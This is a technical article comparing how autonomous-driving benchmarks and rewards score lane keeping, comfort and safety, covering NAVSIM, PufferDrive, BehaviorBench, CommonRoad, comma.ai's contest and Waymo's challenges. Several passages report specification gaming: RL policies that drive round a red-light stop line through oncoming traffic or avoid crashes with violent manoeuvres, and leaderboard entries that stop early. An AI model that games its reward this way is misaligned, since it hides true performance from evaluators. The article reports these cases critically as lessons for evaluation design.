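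Human and planner scores for lane keeping are also hard to compare, because the planners probably receive full marks for scenes in which the human failed. In Chen and colleagues' table, the planners appear to do better, scoring between 90.9% and 97.7% against the human drivers' 87%. But if the human failed in 13% of scenes and the planners received full marks for those, a planner with 97.2% failed in about 3.2% of the remaining scenes, where the human drivers by definition never failed.

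### Follow-up scenes without a human driver

NAVSIM's harder test set, navhard, has a second stage in which the filter can't help. Besides 450 recorded scenes, it contains 5,462 synthetic follow-ups that start where the car might have been a few seconds later, for example further to one side. The developers generated the camera images for these positions in advance. The policy makes a new plan for each follow-up, and the software gives more weight to those that start close to where its first plan ended:

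weight = exp(−d²/0.2)

where d is the distance in metres. A follow-up 30 cm away counts 64% as much as one at exactly the right place, while one a metre away counts less than 1%. The final score multiplies the first-stage score by the weighted average of the second. Cao and colleagues found that the combined score accounts for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores across a range of planners. That supports the total as a cheap substitute for a closed-loop test, but doesn't show that the half-metre rule is right.

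No human drove the follow-ups, so every lane-keeping fault counts. The four planners that Chen and colleagues compare on navhard score 88% to 97% for lane keeping in the first stage but 45% to 61% in the second. Some of the drop may come from losing the filter, and some probably comes from starting off course, which is also the difficulty in comma.ai's lane tests. The half-metre limit itself isn't physically demanding here, since a car that starts one metre off centre and parallel to the lane can get within half a metre in two seconds with a peak lateral acceleration of about 0.4 m/s².

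### Corrections to the evaluator

For a time, NAVSIM's software did not apply the filter properly. GitPedia's *Navsim*, which copies the project's list of changes, records a fix on 29 September 2025. The bug affected both parts of the total: the weighted terms and the product of the four multipliers. According to Chen and colleagues, the corrected software calculates both from the filtered components. Before the fix, a policy could apparently still lose marks in the total for a fault that the filter had removed from the component.

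The correction can raise a policy's score but not lower it, because the filter replaces a component with 1. A newer planner may therefore seem better than an older one partly because its developers used the corrected software.

Chen and colleagues present their table as using the corrected method, but at least one total is inconsistent with it. They list a planner called DiffusionDrive at 84.5. Its four multipliers fall short of 100% by a total of 6.7 points, and its weighted average is 93.1. Even if every loss fell in a different scene, the EPDMS could not be below 93.1 − 6.7 = 86.4. The 84.5 may have come from the older software. Their own planner's score of 92.1 passes the same check.

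A more serious fault can make the filter waive almost every penalty. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that drives straight ahead without information about other road users. With one combination of software libraries, it scored 79.6 on navtest, while the human drivers' paths scored 74.0.

Before simulating a plan, NAVSIM estimates the car's speed from the planned positions. In Wei and colleagues' setup, this calculation was numerically unstable, and in one example it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s. Simulated cars ended up kilometres from the road. The same happened when NAVSIM simulated the human paths, so the human drivers appeared to fail lane keeping, driving direction and drivable area in almost every scene, and the filter then gave every planner full marks for all three.

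Wei and colleagues tested the two causes separately. With the filter off, the human drivers and the blind planner both scored zero. With the filter on and the speeds calculated directly from the positions, the human drivers scored 88.9 and the planner 13.3. The unstable calculation was the original fault, but the filter made the resulting scores high.

Wei and colleagues do not know how many published results this affected, because few papers name the numerical libraries they used. Song and colleagues' human scores cannot come from a complete failure of this kind, since their drivers scored 1.00 for staying on the road, but smaller numerical differences could affect lane keeping. On the 450 recorded navhard scenes, Wei and colleagues tried two other ways of solving the same equations, neither of which sent cars kilometres away. The human drivers failed at least one of the three road and lane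 checks in 12.9% of scenes with one method and 9.1% with the other. With newer libraries and NAVSIM's original method, they passed all three checks in every scene. Song and colleagues found their 13% failure rate in a different set of scenes, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, some human drivers who seem to break the half-metre rule may have broken it only in the simulation.

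## PufferDrive policies that avoid crashes by driving violently

A simulator can make driving policies look safer than they are, even when its scoring code works, if it lets cars move in ways that no passenger would accept. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reported this problem in PufferDrive in September 2026. The share of cars that collided was 0.48% when nothing limited how harshly the policies drove, and 1.65% when acceleration and jerk were held to about the extremes of human driving.

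### What the simulator allows

PufferDrive is a two-dimensional, top-down traffic simulator that the BehaviorBench benchmark also uses. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies can drive 10,000 recorded scenes almost perfectly after about 15 minutes of training on a single graphics processor.

A policy chooses one of seven accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s² and one of 13 steering values every 0.1 seconds, according to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*. The new acceleration takes effect immediately, so a policy that switches from full braking to full acceleration changes the car's acceleration by 8 m/s² in 0.1 seconds, a jerk of 80 m/s³.

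PufferDrive's standard model doesn't limit tyre grip either. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and found that the cars took sharp curves at physically impossible speeds. They therefore capped each car's total acceleration at between 6.9 and 12.8 m/s², depending on a randomly chosen level of grip, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. The cap prevents impossible driving but still allows violent driving, since even its lowest value is well above nuPlan's lateral limit of 4.89 m/s².

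The default rewards also give a policy little reason to drive gently. It gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The guide also lists a "jerk penalty", but its formula uses the change in speed per second, which is acceleration. A policy loses 0.0008 points per step for braking at 4 m/s², so it could brake that hard for about two minutes before the total penalty matched that of one collision.

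### Where the comfort limits come from

Rothenhäusler and colleagues took their limits from the Occupant's Preference Metric. Bae, Moon and colleagues (2020) developed this metric in *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* so that an automated car could adapt its driving to its passengers. The metric sets a permitted region of longitudinal and lateral acceleration and a maximum jerk, with values based on several kinds of evidence.

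| Origin | Acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Standing metro passengers | 0.93 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ |
| Seated passengers | about 2 m/s² | 0.9 m/s³ |
| Extremes of observed human driving | 3.07 m/s² speeding up, 5.08 m/s² braking, about 4 m/s² sideways | usually under 2 m/s³, except in emergency braking |

The limits in the first row suit a bus. *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (Bae, Moon and Seo, 2019) plans a shuttle's speed with acceleration limited to 0.9 m/s² and jerk to 0.6 m/s³ in every direction. The "normal" profile in the PufferDrive study draws on the second row and the "aggressive" profile on the third.

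The jerk values are less well supported than the acceleration values because Bae and colleagues could not measure jerk on the road. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) gives average peak longitudinal jerks of 19.3 for men and 20.5 for women in its test drives, apparently in m/s³. These are about ten times the 2 m/s³ in the last row. Differences in smoothing could explain much of the gap, but 2 m/s³ may not be the upper limit of jerk in human driving.

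### Putting a price on discomfort

The simplest remedy is to lower the reward whenever the car drives roughly. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a reward that penalized harsh acceleration and jerk. The policies learned in a simulator called Gigaflow by driving among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion km. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a similar reward.

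A penalty discourages rough driving but doesn't rule it out. Sisask and colleagues subtract up to 0.01 points for each tenth of a second in which a car's longitudinal or lateral acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points, and hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s loses up to 2. At the highest penalties, and ignoring any discount on later rewards, a policy should accept up to 2.5 seconds of rough driving to reach a waypoint it would otherwise miss, and up to 20 seconds to avoid the collision.

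The second trade is reasonable, but many passengers would object to the first. A larger penalty would discourage the first trade, but would also make the policy less likely to brake hard in an emergency. Jaeger and colleagues set the jerk limit for the comfort term in CaRL's reward at 30 m/s³ in CARLA, so only very violent motion counted.

### Clipping commands and recomputing them

Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead prevent the car from exceeding the limits. Clipping does this by replacing any command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. The difficulty is that the permitted range of steering shrinks rapidly with speed. In a simple model of a car with wheelbase L and steering angle δ,

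a_lat = v² tan δ/L

so doubling the speed v cuts the permitted value of tan δ to a quarter. Sisask and colleagues had already replaced some of PufferDrive's sharpest steering angles with smaller ones, because their cars struggled to stay aligned with the road. Their 13 commands are 0, 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 and 38 degrees, to either side. The table shows what would remain of these after clipping to a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², for a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase.

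| Speed | Largest permitted angle | Different commands left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 23° | 11 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.2° | 7 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.5° | 3 |

At 72 km/h, the policy can only steer straight ahead or as far as the limit allows to either side. Six of its 13 commands produce the same left turn, and another six produce the same right turn. The researchers call this "grid collapse".

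A jerk limit narrows the choice further by restricting how much the acceleration can change in one step. A limit of 2 m/s³ allows a change of at most 0.2 m/s² in a 0.1-second step, but PufferDrive's acceleration commands are 1.33 m/s² apart. If a car is accelerating at 0.6 m/s², the permitted range is 0.4 to 0.8 m/s², which contains none of the seven commands. Clipping raises the lower commands to 0.4 m/s² and reduces the higher ones to 0.8 m/s², so the policy can't hold the car's acceleration steady.

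The researchers' own method recomputes the commands at every step so that they all fall within the permitted range. If the jerk limit is j, the lateral acceleration limit is A and a step lasts Δt, the next lateral acceleration must lie between

max(−A, a_lat − jΔt) and min(A, a_lat + jΔt)

Solving the steering equation for δ at these two values gives the smallest and largest steering angles. The software sets the outermost commands to those angles and gives each of the others a different angle between them. For a car going straight at 10 m/s with j = 2 m/s³, the 13 commands cover only 0.31° to either side.

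The calculation also has to allow for changes in speed. A car speeding up at 3 m/s² on a bend of 50 m radius has a lateral jerk of 1.2 m/s³ at 10 m/s, even if the steering doesn't move. The car's motion can therefore exceed the limits even when the steering and acceleration commands are each limited separately. For this reason, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count violations in the car's resulting motion rather than in its commands.

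### More comfort, more collisions

The researchers trained each type of policy three times on 80,000 recorded scenes and tested it on 10,000 others. In each scene, a single policy controlled all the vehicles for up to 9.1 seconds. Some policies commanded acceleration and steering, while others commanded jerk directly. One of the jerk policies used PufferDrive's standard jerk commands, and another used a smaller fixed set of commands that stay within the limits at any speed.

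| What the policy commands | Limits | Goals reached | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and steering rate | none | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Acceleration and steering angle | none | 98.79% | 0.49% | 0.27% |
| Jerk | none | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk, smaller fixed set | aggressive | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Acceleration and steering rate, clipped | aggressive | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
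| Acceleration and steering rate, recomputed | aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Jerk, smaller fixed set | normal | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
| Acceleration and steering rate, clipped | normal | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Acceleration and steering rate, recomputed | normal | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The first two policies exceeded even the aggressive limits in far more than a quarter of their steps, most often the limit on lateral jerk. The worst jerk was about 46 times its limit, and the worst acceleration was nearly twice its limit. The unlimited jerk policy stayed within the acceleration limits but broke the jerk limits more often. Clipping and recomputing almost eliminated violations. The violation rate for the recomputed commands was below 1% according to the study's abstract and below 0.01% according to its conclusion.

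With recomputed commands, the aggressive limits more than tripled the collision rate and nearly tripled the rate of leaving the road, compared with driving without limits. The normal limits more than quadrupled both rates. These are large increases for a safety comparison, although Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that the limits reduce performance only slightly, because the share of goals reached fell by less than two percentage points.

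The comfort-limit results are also the best evidence for the main claim that PufferDrive policies avoid crashes by driving violently. The limit should have made little difference if the unlimited policies had avoided crashes by detecting hazards early and slowing down gently. In hand-built test scenes, acceleration and jerk rose sharply past the limits just before sharp turns and collisions, which is consistent with the policies reacting at the last moment.

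Some of the extra collisions may have causes other than blocked evasive manoeuvres. The unlimited jerk policy could brake with a jerk of 15 m/s³, but it collided more than twice as often as the other unlimited policies. The researchers think this is because jerk affects a car's position less directly, which makes driving harder to learn. Learning to drive within limits may also be harder, and longer training might narrow the gap in collisions. The other cars in each scene ran the same policy, so the limits also made it harder for them to get out of the way.

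The violation rate is weaker evidence of violent driving than it looks. On PufferDrive's standard grid, the smallest possible change of acceleration is 1.33 m/s² in 0.1 seconds, a jerk of 13.3 m/s³. A policy therefore breaks a jerk limit of 2 m/s³ whenever it changes its acceleration, even to ease off the brake. UN Regulation No. 79 averages lateral jerk over half a second, and the same change averaged that way is only 2.7 m/s³. Some of the violations must reflect the coarse commands rather than dangerous driving.

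Recomputing the commands works only slightly better than clipping them. Under the aggressive limits, it raised the share of goals reached by 0.12 percentage points, and the difference in collisions was about the size of the spread between training runs. The researchers say the same pattern holds under the normal limits, but there recomputing led to more collisions than clipping, 2.27% against 2.12%. The method's benefit may be clearer in difficult manoeuvres. In a slalom round parked cars, the policy with recomputed commands reached its goals, while the one with the smaller set of jerk commands strayed from its route and missed them.

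A ride can also be uncomfortable when the policy stays within the aggressive limits. The policy with recomputed commands spent about 74% of its steps between the normal and aggressive limits for longitudinal acceleration, and about half between those for jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues present this as a sign that the policy had not become timid. A passenger would feel the car accelerate or brake hard most of the time, even though its violation rate is almost zero.

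### Braking in an emergency

A car may need to exceed a hard limit to avoid hitting someone, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues accept that tighter limits reduce a policy's ability to react. They reply that developers can choose looser limits, and that the aggressive profile rules out only what a human would not do, because its limits are at the extremes of human driving.

That reply works better for acceleration than for jerk. Bae and colleagues' jerk limit of 2 m/s³ explicitly excludes emergency braking, the case in dispute. The table shows how far a car would travel after it starts to brake from 50 km/h if the limit applied as its deceleration increased.

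| Braking | Maximum deceleration | Jerk | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157's first driver model | 7.6 m/s² | 12.7 m/s³ | 17 m |
| Extremes of observed driving | 5.08 m/s² | 2 m/s³ | 35 m |
| Seated passengers' limits | 2 m/s² | 0.9 m/s³ | 63 m |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from jerk. A car that could brake at 5.08 m/s² immediately would stop in 19 m. With a jerk limit of 2 m/s³, the car takes 2.5 seconds to reach that deceleration and travels 30 m in that time. If a pedestrian stepped out 25 m ahead, the UN's "competent and careful" driver would stop in time as long as they started braking within about half a second, but the jerk-limited car would hit the pedestrian even if it reacted instantly.

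The limits are still useful for testing because they stop a policy from making up for late reactions with manoeuvres that a real car might not be able to perform, and they put competing policies under the same conditions. A real car needs an exception for emergencies, perhaps limits that loosen when gentle braking can no longer prevent a crash.

A policy trained with such an exception might learn to brake late so that the looser limits apply. Sisask and colleagues' policies exploited a similar gap in the rules at traffic lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane.

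## Weighted scores and the trade-offs they imply

Hard limits on acceleration and jerk keep comfort separate from a policy's other goals. Most benchmarks and training rewards instead add comfort to other measures, which fixes an exchange rate between them. If the total penalty is ax + by, one extra unit of x adds as much as a/b extra units of y. EPDMS, for example, deducts 2/16 for either a lane-keeping fault or a comfort fault. Developers rarely state these rates, but readers can calculate them from the formula.

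### Tracking against jerk in comma.ai's contest

comma.ai's public contest is for the controller that turns openpilot's plans into steering torque. According to comma.ai's blog post on the contest, the usual kind of controller causes noticeable driving problems. Each entry steers a simulated car and tries to match a target lateral acceleration. comma.ai's *comma Controls Challenge v2* gives the score, where lower is better:

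total = 50 × tracking cost + jerk cost

The tracking cost is 100 times the mean squared error in lateral acceleration, and the jerk cost is 100 times the mean squared lateral jerk. If e and j are the root-mean-square values,

total = 5000e² + 100j²

An error of 0.1 m/s² therefore costs 50 points, as much as a jerk of 0.71 m/s³.

The weight of 50 also determines how closely a controller should follow the target. Suppose the target swings from side to side as a sine wave with angular frequency ω, and the car reproduces a share g of each swing. The cost is then proportional to

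50(1 − g)² + ω²g²

which is lowest when g = 50/(50 + ω²). For a swing that repeats every two seconds, the best share is 84%. For one that repeats every half second it is about 24%, so a good controller mostly ignores such quick changes. With a weight of 5 instead of 50, the best share for the two-second swing would be only 34%.

comma.ai has changed the costs at least once, to "incentivize more aggressive and interesting solutions". That is a reasonable aim for a contest, but it is no evidence of what passengers prefer.

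Tracking error is also only loosely related to lane position. If nothing corrects it, a steady error of 0.1 m/s² moves the car 20 cm sideways in two seconds and 1.25 m in five. An error with the same root mean square, and therefore the same tracking cost, moves the car less than 4 mm to each side if it changes direction every half second.

### BehaviorBench's price for half a metre

BehaviorBench scores lane position directly. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built it to test policies in PufferDrive against several kinds of simulated traffic. The score for one scene is

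score = S × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring)

S is 1 if the car reaches its goal without causing a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The other terms lie between 0 and 1:

- Centring is 1 − d̄/2, where d̄ is the average distance in metres from the nearest lane centre. It stays at zero beyond 2 m.
- Comfort is 1 − V/3T, where T is the number of time steps. At each step, V rises by one for each limit the car exceeds: 3 m/s² of longitudinal acceleration, 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and 5 m/s³ of jerk in either direction.
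- Alignment is the share of steps in which the car's heading is within 15° of the lane's direction.

The centring term is linear, so its price is easy to calculate.

| Fault throughout the drive | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Jerk above 5 m/s³ at every step | 0.067 |
| 0.5 m from the lane centre | 0.075 |
| All three comfort limits broken at every step | 0.20 |
| 2 m or more from the lane centre | 0.30 |
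| Heading more than 15° off | 0.50 |

A smooth car that stays half a metre off centre therefore scores lower than a perfectly centred one that exceeds the jerk limit at every step. In the Leeds simulator, lateral acceleration clearly reduced passengers' comfort and lateral offset did not, which suggests the opposite ranking. There may be other reasons to reward centring, such as keeping clear of the next lane, but they would have to be strong to justify this weighting.

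Quick lane changes also score better than slow ones. On the smooth curve used earlier, a car averages 52 cm from the nearest lane centre during a lane change, however long the change takes. In an otherwise perfect nine-second drive, a six-second lane change loses 0.052 points, while a three-second one loses 0.029, even with the penalty for slightly exceeding the jerk limit.

Alignment has the largest weight, but alignment scores probably differ little among policies that follow their lanes. At 10 m/s, a car pointing 15° away from its lane moves sideways at 2.6 m/s, faster than at any moment of the three-second lane change. Among lane-following policies, differences in the total score come mostly from centring and comfort.

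Within one scene, a crash outweighs everything else because it makes the score zero. Averaging over scenes lets small improvements in other scenes offset a crash. If a policy finishes nearly every scene with a score of about 0.9, one extra crash per 100 scenes lowers its average by 0.009. Driving 6 cm closer to the lane centre in all the other scenes raises the average by almost exactly as much.

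### CommonRoad and the trouble with units

CommonRoad is a collection of planning problems from the Technical University of Munich. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger (2017), in *CommonRoad*, let researchers build a cost function from standard parts, most of them a squared quantity added up over the drive:

J = w₁∫a² dt + w₂∫(da/dt)² dt + w₃∫d² dt + …

Here a is acceleration and d is the distance from the lane centre. Each published set of weights has a short code. SM1 comes from the paper's own example of a highway lane change, and WX1 is a simplified version of another planner's weights. *Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition used TR1, and that a jury chose the criteria.

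| Weights | Acceleration | Jerk | Lane offset | Offset that costs as much as 1 m/s² | Offset that costs as much as 1 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM1 | 50 | none | 1 | 7.1 m | none |
| WX1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| TR1 | none | 0.01 | 5 | none | 4.5 cm |

Under SM1, accelerating at 1 m/s² carries the same penalty as driving two lanes away from where the car should be, whereas under WX1 it carries the same penalty as being 10 cm off centre.

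The effect appears in CommonRoad's *Tutorial 07*, which scores one drive with SM1. Acceleration accounts for 1,387 of the total cost of 1,402, and lane offset for 0.3. If the car had been twice as far from the lane centre throughout, the total would have risen by less than 0.1%. With WX1's weights, the same acceleration would add 2.8 to the total and the same lane offset 3.2.

The size of a weight means little by itself because it depends on the units. TR1 gives the steering rate a weight of 22 and longitudinal jerk a weight of 0.01. This 2,200-fold difference doesn't show how much more steering matters, because the steering rate is in radians per second and is typically a few hundredths. In degrees per second, the same cost function would need a steering weight of 0.0067, which is smaller than the one for jerk, and it would still rank every possible drive the same way.

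A trade-off rate can change with the situation even when its units are stated. TR1 has no term for lateral jerk and discourages it only through the steering rate. It applies the same penalty for turning the front wheels at 0.05 radians per second whether the car is travelling at 10 m/s or 30 m/s. In a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase, this produces a lateral jerk of about 1.9 m/s³ at the lower speed and about 17 m/s³ at the higher one.

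Researchers have seldom set these weights by asking passengers. In *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning*, Elsner (2018) reviewed the comfort terms in planners of the time and found few studies that had checked them with live test subjects. Elsner also describes simulations for a self-driving golf car in which researchers varied one weight at a time. A higher weight on lane centring kept the car closer to its path but brought it closer to obstacles.

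### Testing whether a score ranks outcomes sensibly

Judging the exchange rates a score implies requires some idea of what good driving is. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats good driving as a preference over outcomes. Each possible trip τ has a value G(τ), and a policy is as good as the average value of the trips it produces. G should depend on what people care about: reaching the destination, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Because people's interests differ, the right G may differ between regions or companies.

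Jerk is a proxy for an outcome, because passengers feel jolts. Lateral offset measures how closely the car keeps to the lane centre, which is a way to achieve good outcomes rather than an outcome itself. Knox and colleagues call rewarding such methods "shaping" and advise against it. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy scores highest.

They propose eight checks, of which three bear most directly on how a score ranks trips:

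1. Look for shaping, and for a proof or argument that it does no harm.
2. Compare two trips that people would rank the same way. One car drives normally and crashes halfway, while another stays parked. The parked car should score higher.
3. Find the crash rate at which the score is indifferent between driving and staying parked, and compare it with a risk that people would accept.

If p is the probability of a successful trip, indifference in the third check means

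G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. At least 13 used shaping, including rewards for staying near the lane centre. The researchers in one of these, which used a racing game, noted that their car took worse racing lines because it always tried to return to the middle of the track.

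The crash comparisons were possible for nine of the papers. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than the parked car. All nine failed the third check, because none required a policy to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even under the strictest, a policy could pass while crashing 4,666 times as often as that driver. The way researchers chose the rewards may partly explain these results. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

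BehaviorBench's score fails the second check, though less badly than those seven rewards. A car that crashes and a car that never moves both score zero, although people don't consider the two equally bad. A policy with any chance of success therefore scores higher than one that stays parked, even if it crashes in 99 scenes out of 100 and completes only one.

More realistic comparisons have the same problem. Suppose one policy completes 60% of scenes and crashes in the rest, while another completes 59% and stops safely in the rest. If they drive equally well in the scenes they complete, the policy that crashes scores higher. However, Distelzweig and colleagues report collisions separately, so a careful reader can still find the difference.

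PufferDrive's default training reward passes the second check, because a crash subtracts one point and staying still subtracts nothing. But reaching the goal adds only one point, so a policy that crashes on half its trips and reaches the goal on the rest averages the same score as a parked car. For a policy that crashes once per million trips to average that same score, the crash penalty would have to be about a million points.

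Developers have a reason to avoid such large crash penalties, since an untrained policy that loses a million points per crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually to its proper value. Either method would solve the problem early in training, but a huge penalty for a very rare event is still hard to learn from, because training may never include enough crashes to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

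### Training on the score that judges the policy

A poor exchange rate does more harm when developers also train on the score, because training then pushes the policy towards every trade that the score rewards. In BehaviorBench, for example, a car that moves over an extra half metre to pass a cyclist, for three seconds of a nine-second scene, loses 0.025 points. If it would otherwise score about 0.95, a policy that maximises the score should move over only if this reduces the chance of a crash by more than 2.6 percentage points. Most people would give a cyclist more room for a far smaller reduction in risk.

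Distelzweig and colleagues' own planner uses this score while driving. When a rule-based planner called PDM finds no acceptable plan, a learned policy proposes several actions. The software simulates each action for one second and scores the result with the benchmark's formula. On BehaviorBench's harder scenes, with rule-based traffic, the combined planner scored 57.1, compared with 45.1 for the learned policy alone and 24.1 for PDM.

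The combined planner's advantage was much smaller on two benchmarks that use a different score. It scored 92.5 against PDM's 92.1 on a nuPlan test set, and 43.2 against the learned policy's 42.1 on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes built on nuPlan. Its larger lead on BehaviorBench may come partly from using that benchmark's scoring formula, but how much is unclear because the scenes also differ and PDM was designed to do well on nuPlan.

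*RL is dumb but works* (utkarshgill, 2026) gives a clearer example. It describes training a controller for comma.ai's contest with a reward that at first did not match the contest's score. The reward lacked the factor of 50 on tracking and weighted jerk at a hundredth of its proper value. If both mistakes were present together, they largely cancelled, and tracking counted twice as much relative to jerk as it should have. Either mistake alone would have distorted the balance far more. A later correction fixed a timing error in which the reward scored each command using the car's state before the command took effect. The controller eventually scored 42.2, compared with about 85 for a standard feedback controller.

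Most of the remaining cost came from noise in the simulator. With the noise off, the controller's cost fell to about 10 or 11. But the noise on each route is the same every time, so a program that had it in advance could choose steering commands to cancel it. utkarshgill wrote such a program, with a cost of 18.3, but didn't submit it because it wasn't really a controller. Its cost was less than half that of the legitimate entry, but it would be no better at steering a real car.

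People exploit scores too. Suppose a car on CARLA's public leaderboard commits a fault at the end of every tenth of its route, and each fault multiplies its driving score by 0.7. It gets 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 points, for finishing the route, but 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3, for stopping after three tenths. CARLA's organisers found that entrants were ending their drives early for this reason, and in March 2025 they changed the penalty so that stopping early would no longer raise a car's score.

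Knox and colleagues recommend that the training reward match the final score where possible, since a policy trained towards one goal and judged by another will look worse than it is. Their advice depends on the score describing outcomes people want. For a score built on lane offset and jerk thresholds, developers need another check that was not used in training, such as different noise, different traffic or ratings from passengers.

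### What a single total is good for

Anyone choosing between two policies must weigh comfort against lane position, and without a formula they leave the trade-off unstated. A published formula lets others calculate how much added discomfort cancels out a given improvement in lane position, and object to that trade-off. It also produces a ranking, which a contest needs, and a single number to maximise, which most training methods need.

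The CommonRoad competition shows what happens when a weighted score leaves out part of the trade-off. A plan's score counts only if the plan reaches the goal without colliding, leaving the road or requiring impossible manoeuvres. Huang and colleagues compared the 2023 and 2024 winners on 360 problems.

| Planner | Problems solved | Average cost on the 131 problems both solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 winner | 186 | 3.2 |
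| 2024 winner | 243 | 6.9 |

The 2024 planner solves more problems than the 2023 planner, but its solutions are worse on average. Huang and colleagues leave the choice to the reader. Their figures imply that the two would tie if each unsolved problem were assigned a cost of about 15, roughly twice the 2024 planner's average on the problems it solved. The 2024 planner is the better choice for anyone who thinks failing to find a safe plan is worse than that.

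However, a weighted sum can never select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three plans score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.55, 0.55) for discomfort and lane offset, where lower is better. If the weights add up to one, the third plan's weighted sum is always 0.55, while the lower of the other two sums is never above 0.5. The third plan therefore always loses, although many people would choose it. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, propose judging a plan by its largest weighted score instead of the sum. With equal weights, the third plan then scores 0.275 and the other two score 0.5.

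### Rules in strict order

Another way to avoid exchange rates is to put the rules in order of priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for the cars of the automated-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it. When one rule has priority over another, no improvement on the lower rule can make up for a worse violation of the higher one. The order can be partial, so the designers do not have to rank every pair of rules.

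*Rally Estonia Challenge 2023 Results*, from the University of Tartu's Autonomous Driving Lab, describes a contest at the university that used a simple ranking. The model with the fewest crashes in simulation won, and the jerkiness of its steering mattered only in a tie. A "crash" meant straying more than a metre from the path that a human driver had taken. This rule effectively gives position infinite weight relative to comfort, so a model that jerked the wheel constantly but stayed within a metre would beat a smooth one that once strayed 1.01 m.

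Strict priority works there because crashes are counted in whole numbers, so ties are common. If the contest had ranked models by average offset in millimetres, they would rarely have tied, and jerkiness would hardly ever have counted. Designers can make jerkiness matter again by ignoring offsets below some limit, but then they have to choose the limit.

Strict priority is also hard to apply to risk. Every trip carries some chance of a collision, so if reducing that chance always comes first, the car should stay parked. Knox and colleagues' third check relies on people accepting some small risk in order to arrive, as everyone who travels by car does. A workable order of priorities needs a level of risk below which other goals count.

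*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) groups rules into classes of equal priority. If lane position and comfort share a class, the original problem returns, because ranking a plan that violates one against a plan that violates the other requires another method of comparison.

A weighted sum can sometimes reproduce a strict order of priorities. If the jerk penalty never exceeds 10, a penalty of 11 per crash means that avoiding a crash always outweighs reducing jerk. Such weights may not exist for continuous quantities. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) studies when they do for one class of planning problems.

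### Separate measures

Evaluators can also report each measure separately, since a total can hide large differences. In Distelzweig and colleagues' results on interPlan, PDM and the learned policy have nearly the same score but drive very differently.

| Measure on interPlan | PDM | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| No at-fault collision | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| Comfort | 93.8 | 11.3 |
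| Progress along the route | 44.9 | 69.6 |
| Correct driving direction | 100 | 61.3 |

PDM drives comfortably but often gets stuck. The learned policy gets further along the route, but it nearly always fails the comfort check and often drives on the wrong side. The total scores don't show that a developer would need to fix quite different things in each.

Separate measures show which of two policies is better only when one is at least as good on all of them. That policy then wins under any set of positive weights. Otherwise the reader has to decide how much comfort a given amount of progress is worth. As a benchmark reports more measures, one policy leads on all of them less often, and developers can more easily advertise whichever measure favors their own policy. Publishing the weighted total alongside its parts limits this, because readers who dislike the weights can substitute their own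 and see whether the ranking changes.

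## Waymo's comparisons with human drivers and human ratings

Most of the scores described so far depend on someone's choice of an ideal lane position, a jerk limit or a set of weights. Waymo runs two public benchmarks that use human driving or human ratings as the standard instead. One compares the motion of simulated vehicles with recorded traffic, and the other compares a planned path with paths that human raters have scored.

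### The Sim Agents Challenge

Developers test driving software among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians, or "sim agents". Agents that replay a recording can't react when the software does something that didn't happen in the recording, and agents that follow simple rules yield too readily. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for agents that behave like real road users. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. They must also simulate the automated car, which Waymo judges the same way as the other road users, according to its *Sim Agents*.

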